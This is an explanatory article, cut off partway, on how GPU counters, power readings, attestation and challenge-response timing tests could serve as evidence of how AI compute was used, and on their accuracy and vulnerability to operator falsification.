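# GPU utilisation telemetry as evidence of how AI compute was used after deployment

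## What does it mean to say how intensively a GPU was used?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Training and running AI models consists mostly of repetitive arithmetic, so data centres install GPUs by the thousand, and some governments have written rules that depend on how much of this arithmetic a developer has done. Utilisation telemetry means measurements of a chip's activity. These can come from the chip itself, from timing its answers to test tasks, or from an outside instrument such as a power meter. Their value as evidence matters once the chip is in service, when the operator (whoever runs it) makes a claim about its use and a verifier (such as a regulator, an auditor, a cloud provider or the other party to a treaty) wants to check that claim.

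The first difficulty is that the industry has several definitions of "used". They are easier to understand with some knowledge of the chip's parts.

### The parts of a data-centre GPU

The H100, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA (2022), is one example, though NVIDIA has since released faster models. Its larger version has 16,896 general-purpose cores, which are small processors that can run many kinds of program, and 528 tensor cores, which only multiply matrices (blocks of numbers) and add up the results. For 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training, NVIDIA's preliminary figures give a peak of about 10^15 operations per second on the tensor cores and 120 × 10^12, about an eighth as much, on the general-purpose cores. AI work relies heavily on the tensor cores. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites workload studies in which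 matrix multiplication makes up over 90% of a large language model's floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that people count to measure compute.

The cores also need data to work on. The same package holds 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which stores the weights of a running model (the numbers set by training), and the cores can read it at 3 TB per second. The link between the GPU and its host computer, the ordinary server that sends it programs and data, carries only 64 GB per second in each direction. Reading 80 GB therefore takes about 27 milliseconds from the GPU's own memory and 1.25 seconds over the link. A verifier might hope to detect a gap that wide from outside.

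### Three measures of use

Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours each was in use or available, are the crudest measure. Anyone who rents out GPUs has to record them for billing. But an H100 can perform anywhere from zero to 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour. *Piccolo* (2026), a report on training models for decision-making, gives a typical conversion from chip-hours to operations. Its 647 training attempts on one model took about 6,300 accelerator-hours, or 2.8 × 10^21 operations at a reference peak rate. The report correctly warns that the number of operations actually executed depends on the speed the chips achieved.

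Time utilisation is the share of time in which a GPU was running any program. Intel defines GPU utilisation this way in the documentation of its VTune profiler, a tool for finding out why software is slow. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, quotes an estimate by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that GPU servers do useful work 75% to 85% of the time. A high percentage may not mean that a GPU was used intensively, because a program that runs continuously on just one of the 16,896 cores gives a time utilisation of 100%.

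FLOP utilisation is a stricter measure. It is the number of arithmetic operations the chip performed, divided by the most it could have performed in that time. An H100 with every general-purpose core fully busy and its tensor cores idle would reach only about 12% of its 16-bit peak. Real training runs do better than that. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, puts typical utilisation in large distributed training runs at around 30–50%, and attributes the shortfall to factors including memory bottlenecks and network delays. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for the steady phase of pretraining (the long first stage of training) on a newer NVIDIA chip, and an average of 18% when the slow warm-up after restarts is included.

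Part of the shortfall arises because utilisation is calculated against the advertised peak, which chips rarely reach. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes a test of plain matrix multiplication, about the most favourable task there is, on single processors from two supercomputers. One reached 90% of the advertised peak and the other 65%. An NVIDIA guide gave 82% for a third system.

The numerator of the *Beam* figure includes only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. It leaves out recomputation, which means calculating some intermediate results a second time to save memory. If the run recomputed anything, its chips did more arithmetic than the 21% figure includes. Engineers have good reason to leave recomputation out when they measure how efficiently a model trained, but a verifier who wants to know how much the chips did has to count it.

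### From chips to operations

The measures come together in one formula:

compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × FLOP utilisation

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models estimate training compute as C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of GPUs, L is how long they ran, H is their peak operations per second and U is their average utilisation. In one worked example, the developer of an image-generating model had reported 200,000 GPU-hours in its published description of the model. With a peak of 300 × 10^12 operations per second and a utilisation of 50%, the total comes to about 10^23 operations. The 50% was an assumption, and utilisation is usually the hardest of the four terms for an outsider to check.

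How intensively a fleet of GPUs was used can determine whether it performed enough operations to reach a regulatory threshold. A fleet of 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, could perform at most 20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15, or about 1.6 × 10^26, operations in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds). US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for large training runs at 10^26 operations.

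| Utilisation put into the formula | Operations in 90 days | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (full use) | 1.6 × 10^26 | above |
| 75–85% (time utilisation, put in by mistake) | 1.2–1.3 × 10^26 | above |
| 70% | 1.1 × 10^26 | above |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | below |
| 18% (the *Beam* average) | 2.8 × 10^25 | below |

In every row the fleet has the same 43.2 million chip-hours, and the bill could be the same too. The fleet crosses the threshold at a FLOP utilisation of about 64%, well above Epoch AI's typical range. A verifier who had only the chip-hours and assumed full use would therefore wrongly suspect an operator who had stayed under the threshold at ordinary efficiency. A verifier who confused time utilisation with FLOP utilisation would make the same mistake.

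A verifier can also underestimate the number of operations. The H100's peak doubles to about 2 × 10^15 operations per second when it works with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. At 40% of that peak, the fleet performs 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and a verifier who assumed 16-bit work would miss half of them.

### Who loses sight of the chips, and who wants it back

A chip maker knows what it sold and who paid, but Monfared and colleagues point out that it cannot see whether the buyer uses the chip as declared after it ships. The H100 has no built-in sealed log, and an operator with full control of the host can reset or forge the chip's counters.

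Cloud providers can see more about how GPUs are used than chip makers can. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with six commercial providers and on published privacy policies. Providers already record the hardware each customer requests and the hours of use, and they collect data on power consumption and network traffic to keep their clusters running properly. By design, they typically cannot inspect a customer's code or data. When an AI company runs its own data centre, it is both provider and customer, so the only records are its own.

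Cloud providers, regulators and administrators of publicly funded computing need better evidence of how chips are used, for different reasons. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers check whether large customers are meeting their reporting duties, so the providers would need evidence they can defend. Regulators now depend largely on AI companies' own reports, and Heim and colleagues warn that companies have growing incentives to obscure the facts. Administrators of publicly funded computing need assurance that researchers use their allotted compute for the stated purpose, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to provide it without prying as an unsolved problem.

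Export-control agencies care most about whom a chip is working for. A cloud provider that might have to refuse service to a customer with links to a foreign military, for instance, needs identity checks, because telemetry can at best show that a chip is working and how hard. States that bind each other by treaty are the most demanding users of evidence about compute use, since each may suspect the other of controlling all the measuring instruments in a data centre. For such states, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI. It argues for including compute accounting (working out and documenting how much computation was used, by whom and for what) and discusses what to do when the findings are ambiguous.

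### Idle, this much, this kind

An operator can claim that a GPU was idle, that it did a specific amount of work, or that it did a specific kind of work. Evidence that settles one claim may have no bearing on the others.

A claim that a chip was idle is a claim about time utilisation. One reliable sign of activity refutes it, but confirming it is much harder, because a chip that was idle at every inspection may have been busy between inspections. Some power draw is also consistent with idleness, because idle GPU servers still draw around 20% of their rated power, according to an estimate quoted by the Uptime Institute.

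Heim and colleagues distinguish two estimates of the amount of work done. The theoretical estimate multiplies the peak speed of the chips assigned to a customer by the time they were available and an assumed utilisation, so it needs only billing data. The empirical estimate uses measurements such as core activity, memory traffic or power draw. Assuming full utilisation, the theoretical estimate for the 20,000-chip fleet over 90 days is 1.6 × 10^26 operations, even if the chips were idle the whole time. An empirical estimate would be lower, but it too is only an upper bound on the operations used by any particular job, since some of those it counts may belong to other work.

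An upper limit on a customer's total compute can be enough to rule out a large training run. If all the customer's chips together could have performed fewer than 10^26 operations, then no single training run on them passed that threshold, and the verifier doesn't need to know what the chips were used for. However, this reasoning only clears customers with small fleets, who were already of least interest.

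Identifying what kind of work the chips did is a separate task, which Heim and colleagues call workload classification. The same chips could spend the same months on one large training run, several small ones, or running a finished model to answer users' questions, and the total number of operations might be identical. To tell these apart, a verifier needs to know both the quantity of activity and its pattern, such as how many chips work together, how steady the load is, and how the chips exchange data.

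### Whose equipment takes the measurement?

A reading is only as reliable as the equipment that produced it, and after deployment the operator usually controls that equipment. Monfared and colleagues describe four situations, which differ in how much of the equipment the verifier can trust.

In the harshest scenario, the verifier must assume that the operator may have modified both the host computer and the GPU's built-in software, or may be presenting a simulated machine. Remote attestation, in which hardware sends a signed statement about its identity and the software it has loaded, fails under these conditions. The verifier can still send the GPU a task and time the reply on its own clock. A late reply may mean that another task is slowing this one by using the same part of the chip, which is called contention, or that data that should have been in the GPU's memory had to come from somewhere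 else.

On a protected host, part of the server's main processor is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area meant to keep code and data safe from whoever controls the rest of the machine. The verifier can use it to generate the random values for a test and log the responses. However, the verifier still cannot see inside the GPU, and nothing guarantees that the GPU behaves correctly.

Some vendors offer a confidential-computing mode, such as NVIDIA's on the H100, in which the host and GPU communicate over a secure channel. This gives telemetry some basic protection, but Monfared and colleagues note that it guarantees neither control over the firmware nor a proper account of the resources used. These limits are unsurprising because the mode is designed to keep a customer's work private.

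In the last arrangement, the verifier can trust the whole host server except the GPU, perhaps because the server resists tampering or starts only with approved software, as might be the case at a government-controlled site. The host can test the GPU directly and watch for suspicious delays, although the results are likely to be coarse.

Monfared and colleagues concentrate on the case where nothing is trusted. They have reason to be pessimistic about relying on trusted hardware, since researchers have repeatedly broken the protected environments of Intel and AMD processors, and NVIDIA says its confidential mode is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. But doing without trusted hardware weakens the evidence, and they offer their own measurements as heuristic indicators of use, not as proof. A national regulator with legal power over a domestic cloud provider might reasonably trust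 the host in order to get better data, though a state inspecting a rival's data centre probably could not.

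## What do a GPU's own counters measure, and can they be trusted?

NVIDIA's GPUs continuously measure their own activity, and their operators can read the measurements with free software. Data centres use these readings for maintenance, such as finding a card that is overheating or a job that leaves hardware idle. A verifier using them as evidence has to know what each reading means, how accurate it is, and whose software reported it.

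### The basic counters

NVIDIA's Management Library (NVML) provides the most common readings. The nvidia-smi command, which prints them on screen, uses the same library (NVIDIA, *NVML API Reference Guide*). In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine NVML counters once per second. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 has these counters, and reading them does not measurably slow the chip's work. They do not directly expose the operator's code, data or model weights.

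| Counter | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of time in which any program was running | How much of the chip the program used |
| Memory utilisation | Share of time in which the chip was reading or writing its memory | How much data moved, and how full the memory was |
| Memory used | Megabytes occupied | What the data are, and whether any program is using them |
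| Power draw | Watts, for the whole board | Which activity drew the power |
| Temperature | Degrees Celsius | How much of the heat is due to work and how much to poor cooling |
| Core clock and memory clock | Cycles per second | Whether the cycles did any useful work |
| Link traffic, sent and received | Megabytes per second between GPU and host | Traffic over the faster links that join GPUs to each other |

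The names of the two utilisation counters are misleading, because both counters measure shares of time. NVIDIA's reference entry for both, *nvmlUtilization_t*, defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of the past sample period in which "one or more kernels was executing on the GPU". A kernel is a program, or part of one, that runs on the GPU, and the sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second, depending on the product. Memory utilisation is the percentage of that period in which memory was being accessed, so a GPU whose memory is full but idle scores 0%.

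GPU utilisation can read 100% when only one core is busy, so FLOP utilisation may be very low at the same time. NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100, groups its cores into 108 units called multiprocessors. If a program keeps one of them busy for a whole second while the other 107 are idle, GPU utilisation for that second is 100%. The chip's 16-bit peak is 312 × 10^12 operations per second, and one multiprocessor can supply at most 1/108 of that, or 2.9 × 10^12, so FLOP utilisation is at most 0.9%. If the program spends most of the second waiting for data, FLOP utilisation is even lower, but GPU utilisation is still 100%.

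For *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) carried out almost 3,000 short training runs on six models of GPU, using one GPU at a time. They varied the batch size, which is the number of text examples the chip processes together. AMD's utilisation counter only registers whether the chip is active at all. On the AMD MI210, it read 100% at every batch size, while average FLOP utilisation rose from 1.2% with one example to 44.3% with 128.

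The NVIDIA cards' readings were only slightly more informative. With one example per batch, their GPU utilisation was 40–55%, while the A100's FLOP utilisation was 0.4%. A verifier who took such a reading to mean that the chip was running at about half its arithmetic capacity would overestimate the work done about a hundredfold. The power readings would not have revealed this mistake, because the A100's power draw rose only from 189 to 307 watts between the smallest and largest batches, while its FLOP utilisation rose seventyfold, to 28.1%.

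### What the finer counters add

Data centres can get more detail from NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a separate tool that reads counters built into the hardware. The metrics defined in *Profiling*, a page of the tool's documentation, are much closer to what a verifier needs.

Multiprocessor activity is the share of time that a multiprocessor had at least one group of threads active, averaged over all multiprocessors. The example program above would score 0.9% on this measure instead of 100%. However, threads waiting for data count as active, so NVIDIA treats a reading of at least 80% as necessary but not sufficient for effective use of the chip.

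Tensor activity is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores' pipeline was active. Since matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in AI work, this is the closest counter to a direct measure of FLOP utilisation. Memory activity is the share of cycles in which data moved to or from the GPU's memory, and in practice its maximum is about 80%. Together, the two counters help explain low FLOP utilisation, since a chip with high memory activity and low tensor activity is probably spending its time fetching data.

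To estimate the operations performed, a verifier could multiply tensor activity by the chip's peak speed. An example in NVIDIA's documentation provides a test of this method. An A100 running an artificial load designed to keep the tensor cores busy had tensor activity of about 93% and a measured speed of about 253 × 10^12 operations per second. The advertised peak is 312 × 10^12, so FLOP utilisation was 81%. Multiplying 93% by the peak gives 290 × 10^12, about 15% too high. A likely reason is that the counter records a share of cycles, whereas the advertised peak assumes a particular clock speed. A chip running below that clock speed does fewer operations per second at the same percentage. Adjusting for the clock readings from NVML should remove part of this error, and a verifier could measure the rest with test loads on each model of chip.

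The number format is a bigger problem. The main tensor counter covers both 16-bit floating-point and integer instructions, so a verifier cannot tell from the percentage alone whether to multiply by the H100's 16-bit peak or its 8-bit peak, which is twice as high.

AI developers usually calculate FLOP utilisation without any hardware counters. Enskat and Wiesner give the standard formula:

FLOP utilisation = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second

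Training an ordinary language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a piece of text the model processes), plus a smaller term that grows with the length of the text. A model with 7 billion parameters training on 3,000 tokens per second on one A100 needs about 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 3,000 = 1.26 × 10^14 operations per second, or 40% of the GPU's peak. To check this figure, a verifier would need the model's size and training rate, which normally come from the operator. Tensor activity can be measured without either, and it includes recomputation, which the formula leaves out.

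The finer counters are harder to collect. Reading them requires administrator rights, and DCGM takes one reading per second by default and ten at most. Some GPUs cannot record certain combinations of counters at once, so DCGM switches between groups and estimates the values from samples. The counters also conflict with the tools that programmers use to find slow code, and NVIDIA advises administrators to pause DCGM's collection while those tools run. During a pause, the profiling readings are blank for every GPU which that copy of DCGM monitors, including those that nobody is debugging. An honest operator's log will therefore have gaps. These gaps are not evidence that the GPUs were idle, so a verifier would need another way to account for the missing hours.

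Even more detailed tools exist, but they are unsuitable for continuous monitoring. According to Rahman and Tajdari, one earlier proposal used Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's profiler for individual kernels, which added between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) explore a more practical option, GPM, a newer interface within NVML. They describe nvidia-smi as easy to use but limited, and DCGM as giving better data but needing extra software. They list ease of use among GPM's advantages.

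### FLOP utilisation in training and serving

Large training runs seldom come near the 81% measured under NVIDIA's artificial load. The *Beam* report gives a recent figure of 21% for steady pretraining in a real run, and developers of the largest models seem to publish such figures rarely. At the largest batch size, Enskat and Wiesner measured between 14.9% on a gaming card and 44.3% on the MI210. These figures are not directly comparable with those for large runs. A single GPU loses no time waiting for others, which should raise its score, but they also switched off the faster software that production systems typically use for the model's attention mechanism.

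Serving, which means running a finished model to answer users, can involve far less arithmetic per second. Enskat and Wiesner did not measure serving, but the H100's specifications suggest the range. To produce one token for one user, the chip must read essentially all the weights of an ordinary model from memory. At 3 TB per second and two bytes per weight, it reads 1.5 × 10^12 weights per second. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does 3 × 10^12 operations per second, or 0.3% of its peak. If it produces tokens for 50 users at once, it can use each weight 50 times per reading, and FLOP utilisation can rise to 15%. Utilisation is higher still while the chip processes a long question, because it can work on all the words at once.

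A busy chat service and a quiet one could differ by a factor of 50 or more in operations per chip-hour, even if GPU utilisation is near 100% in both. A verifier who estimates operations from an assumed fraction of peak arithmetic therefore risks a much larger error for serving than for training. For chips that serve one user at a time, assuming the 40% typical of training would overstate the operations performed more than a hundredfold.

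### How accurate are the power readings?

Researchers have compared the power counter's readings with those of external instruments in some detail. Most NVIDIA cards measure power with a shunt resistor, which has a known, very low resistance and sits in the supply line. The voltage across it gives the current, and multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives the power.

In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested over 70 NVIDIA GPUs with a program that switched each card between high and low power at regular intervals. Where they had physical access to a card, they also placed a meter between it and its power supply and recorded 5,000 readings per second.

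NVIDIA's documentation at the time listed an accuracy of ±5 watts for power readings under a steady load. Yang and colleagues found that the error grew in proportion to the power and was within about ±5% in most cases, which is up to 35 watts for a card drawing 700 watts. The cause is probably small variations in the resistors, which give each card its own nearly constant error, so it is safer to compare one card's readings over time than to compare readings from two cards. The errors might cancel out in a large fleet, although Yang and colleagues say this is not guaranteed. NVIDIA seems to have changed its claim since then, because *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites NVIDIA documentation for an error of ±5%.

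Changing loads caused much larger errors. The A100 updates its power reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading averages only the last 25 milliseconds, so the readings miss three-quarters of the running time. When Yang and colleagues ran the same program four times, for about a third of a second each time, nvidia-smi gave readings from 80 to 200 watts. The H100's "instant" reading has the same gap, while its default reading is an average over one second. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU in one package, the "instant" reading covered only 20 of every 100 milliseconds of GPU activity and also included the CPU's power, despite its label.

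These gaps also cause errors in estimates of energy, which is power added up over time. When Yang and colleagues ran nine realistic workloads once each and used the readings uncorrected, the errors averaged 39%. They then repeated each workload many times, inserted short delays so that the sensor sampled different parts of it, and discarded the earliest readings. This reduced the average error to about 5%, roughly the error of the resistor itself.

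A verifier can hardly ask an operator to repeat a months-long training run, but long runs already contain much repetition, and later measurements suggest that this makes the GPU's energy readings more reliable. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, trained 500 small image-recognition models on an H100 in a server connected to a calibrated meter. The energy figures from nvidia-smi had a correlation of only 0.64 with the meter's for single passes through the training data, but 0.99 for complete training runs.

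Much of the error in the short measurements came from the software rather than the sensor. Kocher and colleagues' program should have taken ten readings per second, but in 39% of the passes it took ten or fewer in total, over an average of 11.8 seconds. When they read NVML directly instead of through nvidia-smi in a follow-up with 20 models, the correlation for single passes rose to 0.99. That correlation shows that the two sets of figures rise and fall together, but it does not rule out the constant 5% error that Yang and colleagues found. These results support using the readings as evidence of use over long periods, but much less so over any particular few seconds.

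Some GPUs also keep a running total of the energy they have consumed. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) mainly uses this total, because one-second averages of power are too slow to capture short bursts of work. A verifier could subtract an earlier total from a later one to find the energy used between them, even if readings in between were missed, although any error in the resistor would presumably remain.

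The energy total is not available on every card. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports finding it on data-centre GPUs but not on the workstation and consumer models that many academic groups own. On one set of data-centre cards, nvidia-smi's list of fields suggested that the total was missing, and only a direct query to NVML showed that it was there. The paper also follows two rules that would suit a regulator's records. It notes the mechanism that produced each energy figure, and it never records a missing value as zero, because an unmarked zero would make the energy use look excellent.

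### Who reads the counters?

The measurements above all come from people who wanted accurate data about their own machines, but an operator whose claims are being examined may not want the data to be accurate.

How serious this is depends on who controls the software that delivers the readings. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant from a hardware operator. A tenant rents GPUs and controls the programs that run on them. The cloud provider controls the host's operating system and the hardware, so it can read the counters itself, and the tenant cannot easily alter them. A hardware operator owns the machines and controls all their software, so it could invent numbers when the verifier asks for a reading, or send genuine readings from last month, when the chips were doing permitted work.

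The same counters can therefore be decent evidence about a cloud customer but almost worthless evidence about a company that runs its own data centre, unless someone prevents that company from falsifying the readings. More precise counters do not solve this problem, because the company can forge a precise tensor-activity reading as easily as a coarse GPU utilisation figure.

### What attestation proves

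Attestation is the usual proposal for making data from hardware trustworthy. The manufacturer places a secret signing key in the chip. When the chip starts, it computes a digital fingerprint of the built-in software it has loaded. A verifier later sends a nonce, a random value used only once, and the chip signs the fingerprint and the nonce together. The nonce shows that the response is new and not a copy of an earlier one. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.

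If the key has stayed secret, a successful check shows that a genuine chip of a particular kind took part and that it had loaded approved software. This rules out a simulated GPU and, if the fingerprint covers the firmware, a GPU with modified firmware. Without the check, a verifier could not be sure that the counters belong to a real chip.

But the statement doesn't record how much work the chip did, so a GPU would produce the same attestation after a month of idling as after a month of training. The statement may also not cover the host. An operator who controls the program that reads the counters and passes them on can change the values, even if the chip and its firmware are genuine.

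Attestation also depends on the operator being unable to extract the key or interfere with the protected hardware. In 2025, researchers published new physical attacks on the protected environments of widely used server processors. An operator who owns the building has physical access to the chips for as long as it wants, so these attacks matter more here than in most commercial settings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against tampering among the open challenges for any hardware that would report on AI training, and considers attackers with the resources of a state. It also discusses secure meters and monotonic counters, which can only go up, so an operator could not reset a total.

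### Three guarantees

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier to recognise AI training from the nine NVML counters. They state that it works only if the counters are trustworthy, and they set out three guarantees the hardware would have to provide.

A protected read path would ensure that the monitoring program gets each value from a source the operator cannot alter. For example, the program might run in a sealed area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware, or read the counters through firmware that the chip has checked at startup. Without this protection, an operator who controls the software could forge the values before they were signed, and the signature would not reveal the forgery.

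If the GPU signed its readings with a key rooted in its hardware, nobody along the route to the verifier could substitute the telemetry of some permitted job. A signature alone would not stop an operator from resending old readings, which would still have valid signatures. Rahman and Tajdari therefore want each batch of readings tied to a fresh nonce.

A verified monitor would prevent the operator from replacing the program that interprets the readings with another, such as one that labels all activity as permitted. The attestation would have to cover both the program's code and the learned weights of any classifier inside it, since altering either could have the same effect.

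All three guarantees are necessary, because an operator could defeat any two by attacking the point that the third protects. Rahman and Tajdari present them as requirements and did not build such a system. They describe the remaining work as a hardware security problem. Even a perfect implementation would not make GPU utilisation any more informative about arithmetic, and the power sensor would keep its error of about 5%. The system would also cover only the chips that the verifier knows about.

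### NVIDIA's own monitoring software

NVIDIA sells the chips, defines the counters and runs an attestation service, so it would be well placed to supply part of such a system. It has begun to offer monitoring software, though for a different purpose. As first announced, the software was an optional service that customers would install to help data centres track power spikes, utilisation, memory bandwidth and overheating across their GPUs. The part that runs on the customer's machines was to be open source.

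The product is now generally available under the name Fleet Intelligence. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), NVIDIA introduced it in May 2026, free for data-centre customers whose systems use its Hopper (the H100's generation), Blackwell or Vera Rubin chips. A small program on each host collects telemetry, partly through DCGM, and streams it to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA adds an integrity check using its remote attestation service and a set of reference fingerprints.

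The software can also report where GPUs are. TechSpot, a technology news site, describes a dashboard that shows their location, health and energy efficiency. NVIDIA confirmed to Wccftech, another such site, that its location technology shows which country a chip is operating in and that customers can choose whether to install it. An export-control agency might welcome this, since O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could let owners show that their chips have not reached a forbidden buyer.

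Fleet Intelligence has limits as evidence of use. A customer with something to hide can decline to install it. A customer who does install it manages the program and controls the host it runs on, and so could in principle alter the readings before they are sent. The attestation check makes it harder to pass off a false or modified GPU, but it does not supply the protected read path that Rahman and Tajdari require. The readings go to the customer's dashboard and NVIDIA's cloud, and a regulator would need a law or a contract to see them. The service is more useful to an operator that wants to support its own claims, for instance by giving an auditor several months of tensor-activity and power readings to compare with its declared training runs.

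## How is a challenge-response test of GPU work built?

A company that runs its own data centre can forge any counter reading it reports, so a challenge-response test relies on the verifier's own measurements. The verifier sends the GPU a task, then checks the answer and uses its own clock to time the response. If a correct answer arrives faster than a busy GPU could produce it, the verifier can infer that the GPU was mostly free without trusting the operator's equipment.

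### What a sound test needs

As in attestation, the verifier builds each task around a fresh nonce so that the operator cannot reuse a stored answer. The verifier also has to know the fastest way to solve the task. Suppose the verifier's best program takes ten seconds on an idle H100, and it sets the deadline to match. An operator with a program that takes six seconds could meet the deadline while using 40% of the chip for other work.

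Checking the answer should take far less computation than finding it, since otherwise the verifier would need about as much computing power as the operator. The deadline must be tight enough that a busy chip would miss it, but it must also allow for network delay and normal variation between runs.

Finally, the test must ensure that no other machine could have answered. Otherwise, an operator could forward the task to a spare GPU in the next rack while the GPU under test trains a model. This is probably the hardest requirement to meet remotely.

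### From junk mail to GPUs

The idea of requiring computation in exchange for a service comes from work on junk email. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that a sender should have to compute a moderately hard function of the message, the time and the recipient's address. A ten-second calculation per message would hardly delay an email to a friend, but it would greatly slow a mailing to a million strangers.

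They require such a function to be moderately easy to compute and easy to check, and computing many answers at once must not reduce the work per answer. Their simplest candidate is a square root modulo a prime number, where only the remainder after division by the prime counts. Modulo 23, for example, 5 is a square root of 2, because 5 × 5 = 25 leaves a remainder of 2. Checking a root takes one multiplication, while every known way of finding one takes about 1,000 multiplications or more for a 1,024-bit prime.

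The condition about bulk work matters just as much for GPUs. Dwork and Naor warn against a puzzle in which the sender must find a set of numbers with a given sum, because the sender could prepare once and then solve each new case much faster. A GPU operator who expects thousands of challenges has the same reason to prepare.

According to Abadi in *Moderately Hard Memory Bound Functions*, Adam Back later rediscovered the scheme and built it into a system called HashCash. Such tasks are now known as proof of work. In the email scheme, it made little difference which computer did the calculation or exactly how long it took. Dwork and Naor were also less worried about a broken function than a regulator would have to be. They thought it would do little harm, because a cheat who sent few messages would hardly matter and one who sent many would attract suspicion.

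Security researchers used response time as part of the evidence for whether a device was running the right program. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes two early examples. SWATT (2004) has a device read its own memory in an unpredictable order and compute a checksum, a number that depends on everything it reads. Malicious code could keep a clean copy of the memory it had altered and redirect reads there, but it would have to inspect every read, and the delay would expose it. PIONEER (2005) uses a similar method on a Pentium 4 processor, with a program that computes a checksum of its own code.

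SAGE, presented at a computer systems conference in 2023, extends this approach to NVIDIA's A100. The checksum program occupies all 108 multiprocessors and as many registers (small, fast stores beside the cores) as possible, so any other program running at the same time should slow it down. NVIDIA publishes little about the chip's native instructions, so Ivanov and colleagues had to work out the instruction format before they could write the fastest code. Their version ran about 230% faster than one optimised by NVIDIA's own tools.

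They then tested how small a change they could detect. Over 100 runs, the program took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds. They set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, which an untampered program should exceed about 0.5% of the time. When they added a single instruction that does nothing to a loop of 428 instructions, the shortest time rose to 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit.

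The version tested achieved this precision without self-modifying code, the scheme's defence against an attacker who runs an altered copy of the program from another part of memory. Adding that defence cut the program's speed to 75% of the chip's peak, which leaves some unused capacity that an attacker could exploit. Checking was also slow, because the verifier had to compute the same checksum on an ordinary processor. That took 21.6 seconds on one machine and 102 on another, or roughly 40 to 200 times as long as the GPU had needed.

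SAGE also assumes that the verifier runs in a protected area of the GPU's own host and knows the GPU's exact model and clock speed. The time limit is only about 2 milliseconds above the average, so ordinary variation in network delay could hide the signal from a remote verifier. Ivanov and colleagues propose to rule out help from a distant machine by making the margin smaller than the network delay. That should work against a GPU in another city, but the delay between two machines in one building can be well under a millisecond.

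### Random search with a memory-hungry hash

Monfared and colleagues give up on identifying the exact code and ask how much of a GPU's capacity is available to a puzzle. They built three compute puzzles, each aimed at a different part of the chip. (They also built a memory test, which checks whether data are still in the GPU's own memory.)

The proof of work uses a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. The verifier sends the GPU a timestamp and a random salt, which serves as the nonce. The GPU attaches a candidate number to them, hashes the combination, and checks whether the result is below a target. If not, it tries another candidate. If the hash function is good, nobody knows a better way to find a solution than trying candidates one after another, but the verifier can check a solution with a single hash.

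The test uses the hash function Argon2, which was designed to need a lot of memory so that attackers would find it harder to guess passwords. In the experiments, each attempt needed about 1 MB of working memory, so thousands of simultaneous attempts loaded the GPU's memory as well as its cores. The memory requirement also removes much of the advantage of special-purpose hashing chips, which are very fast at simple hashes.

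The time to a solution depends on luck. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the GPU makes R attempts per second, it finds solutions at an average rate of λ = R × p. The chance that it is still searching after t seconds is close to

e^(−λt)

which is the exponential distribution. Suppose that one attempt in 8,192 succeeds and that a GPU makes 1,000 attempts per second. The average time is then 8.2 seconds. But 37% of searches take longer than that, and 5% take more than three times as long. A search that has already lasted 8 seconds still has 8.2 to go on average, because past failures don't bring a solution any closer.

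One slow answer is therefore weak evidence that a GPU was busy, so the verifier has to combine results from many rounds. It must send a new salt after each solution, or the operator could compute answers in advance and store them.

If the verifier bases the expected rate on ordinary compiled code, an operator with hand-written code could deliver that rate using less than half the chip, provided the speed-up is anything like the one Ivanov and colleagues achieved in SAGE. The verifier would therefore need to write fast code for every GPU model it tests.

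### A chain of squarings

A verifiable delay function is a task with a fixed number of steps that nobody can do in parallel, together with a short proof that the answer is correct. Monfared and colleagues use repeated squaring. The GPU starts from a number g, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a large number N, and does the same to the result, T times in all. The answer is

y = g^(2^T) mod N

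With g = 4, N = 77 and T = 6, the chain runs 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25. Each squaring needs the result of the one before it, so extra cores cannot shorten the chain.

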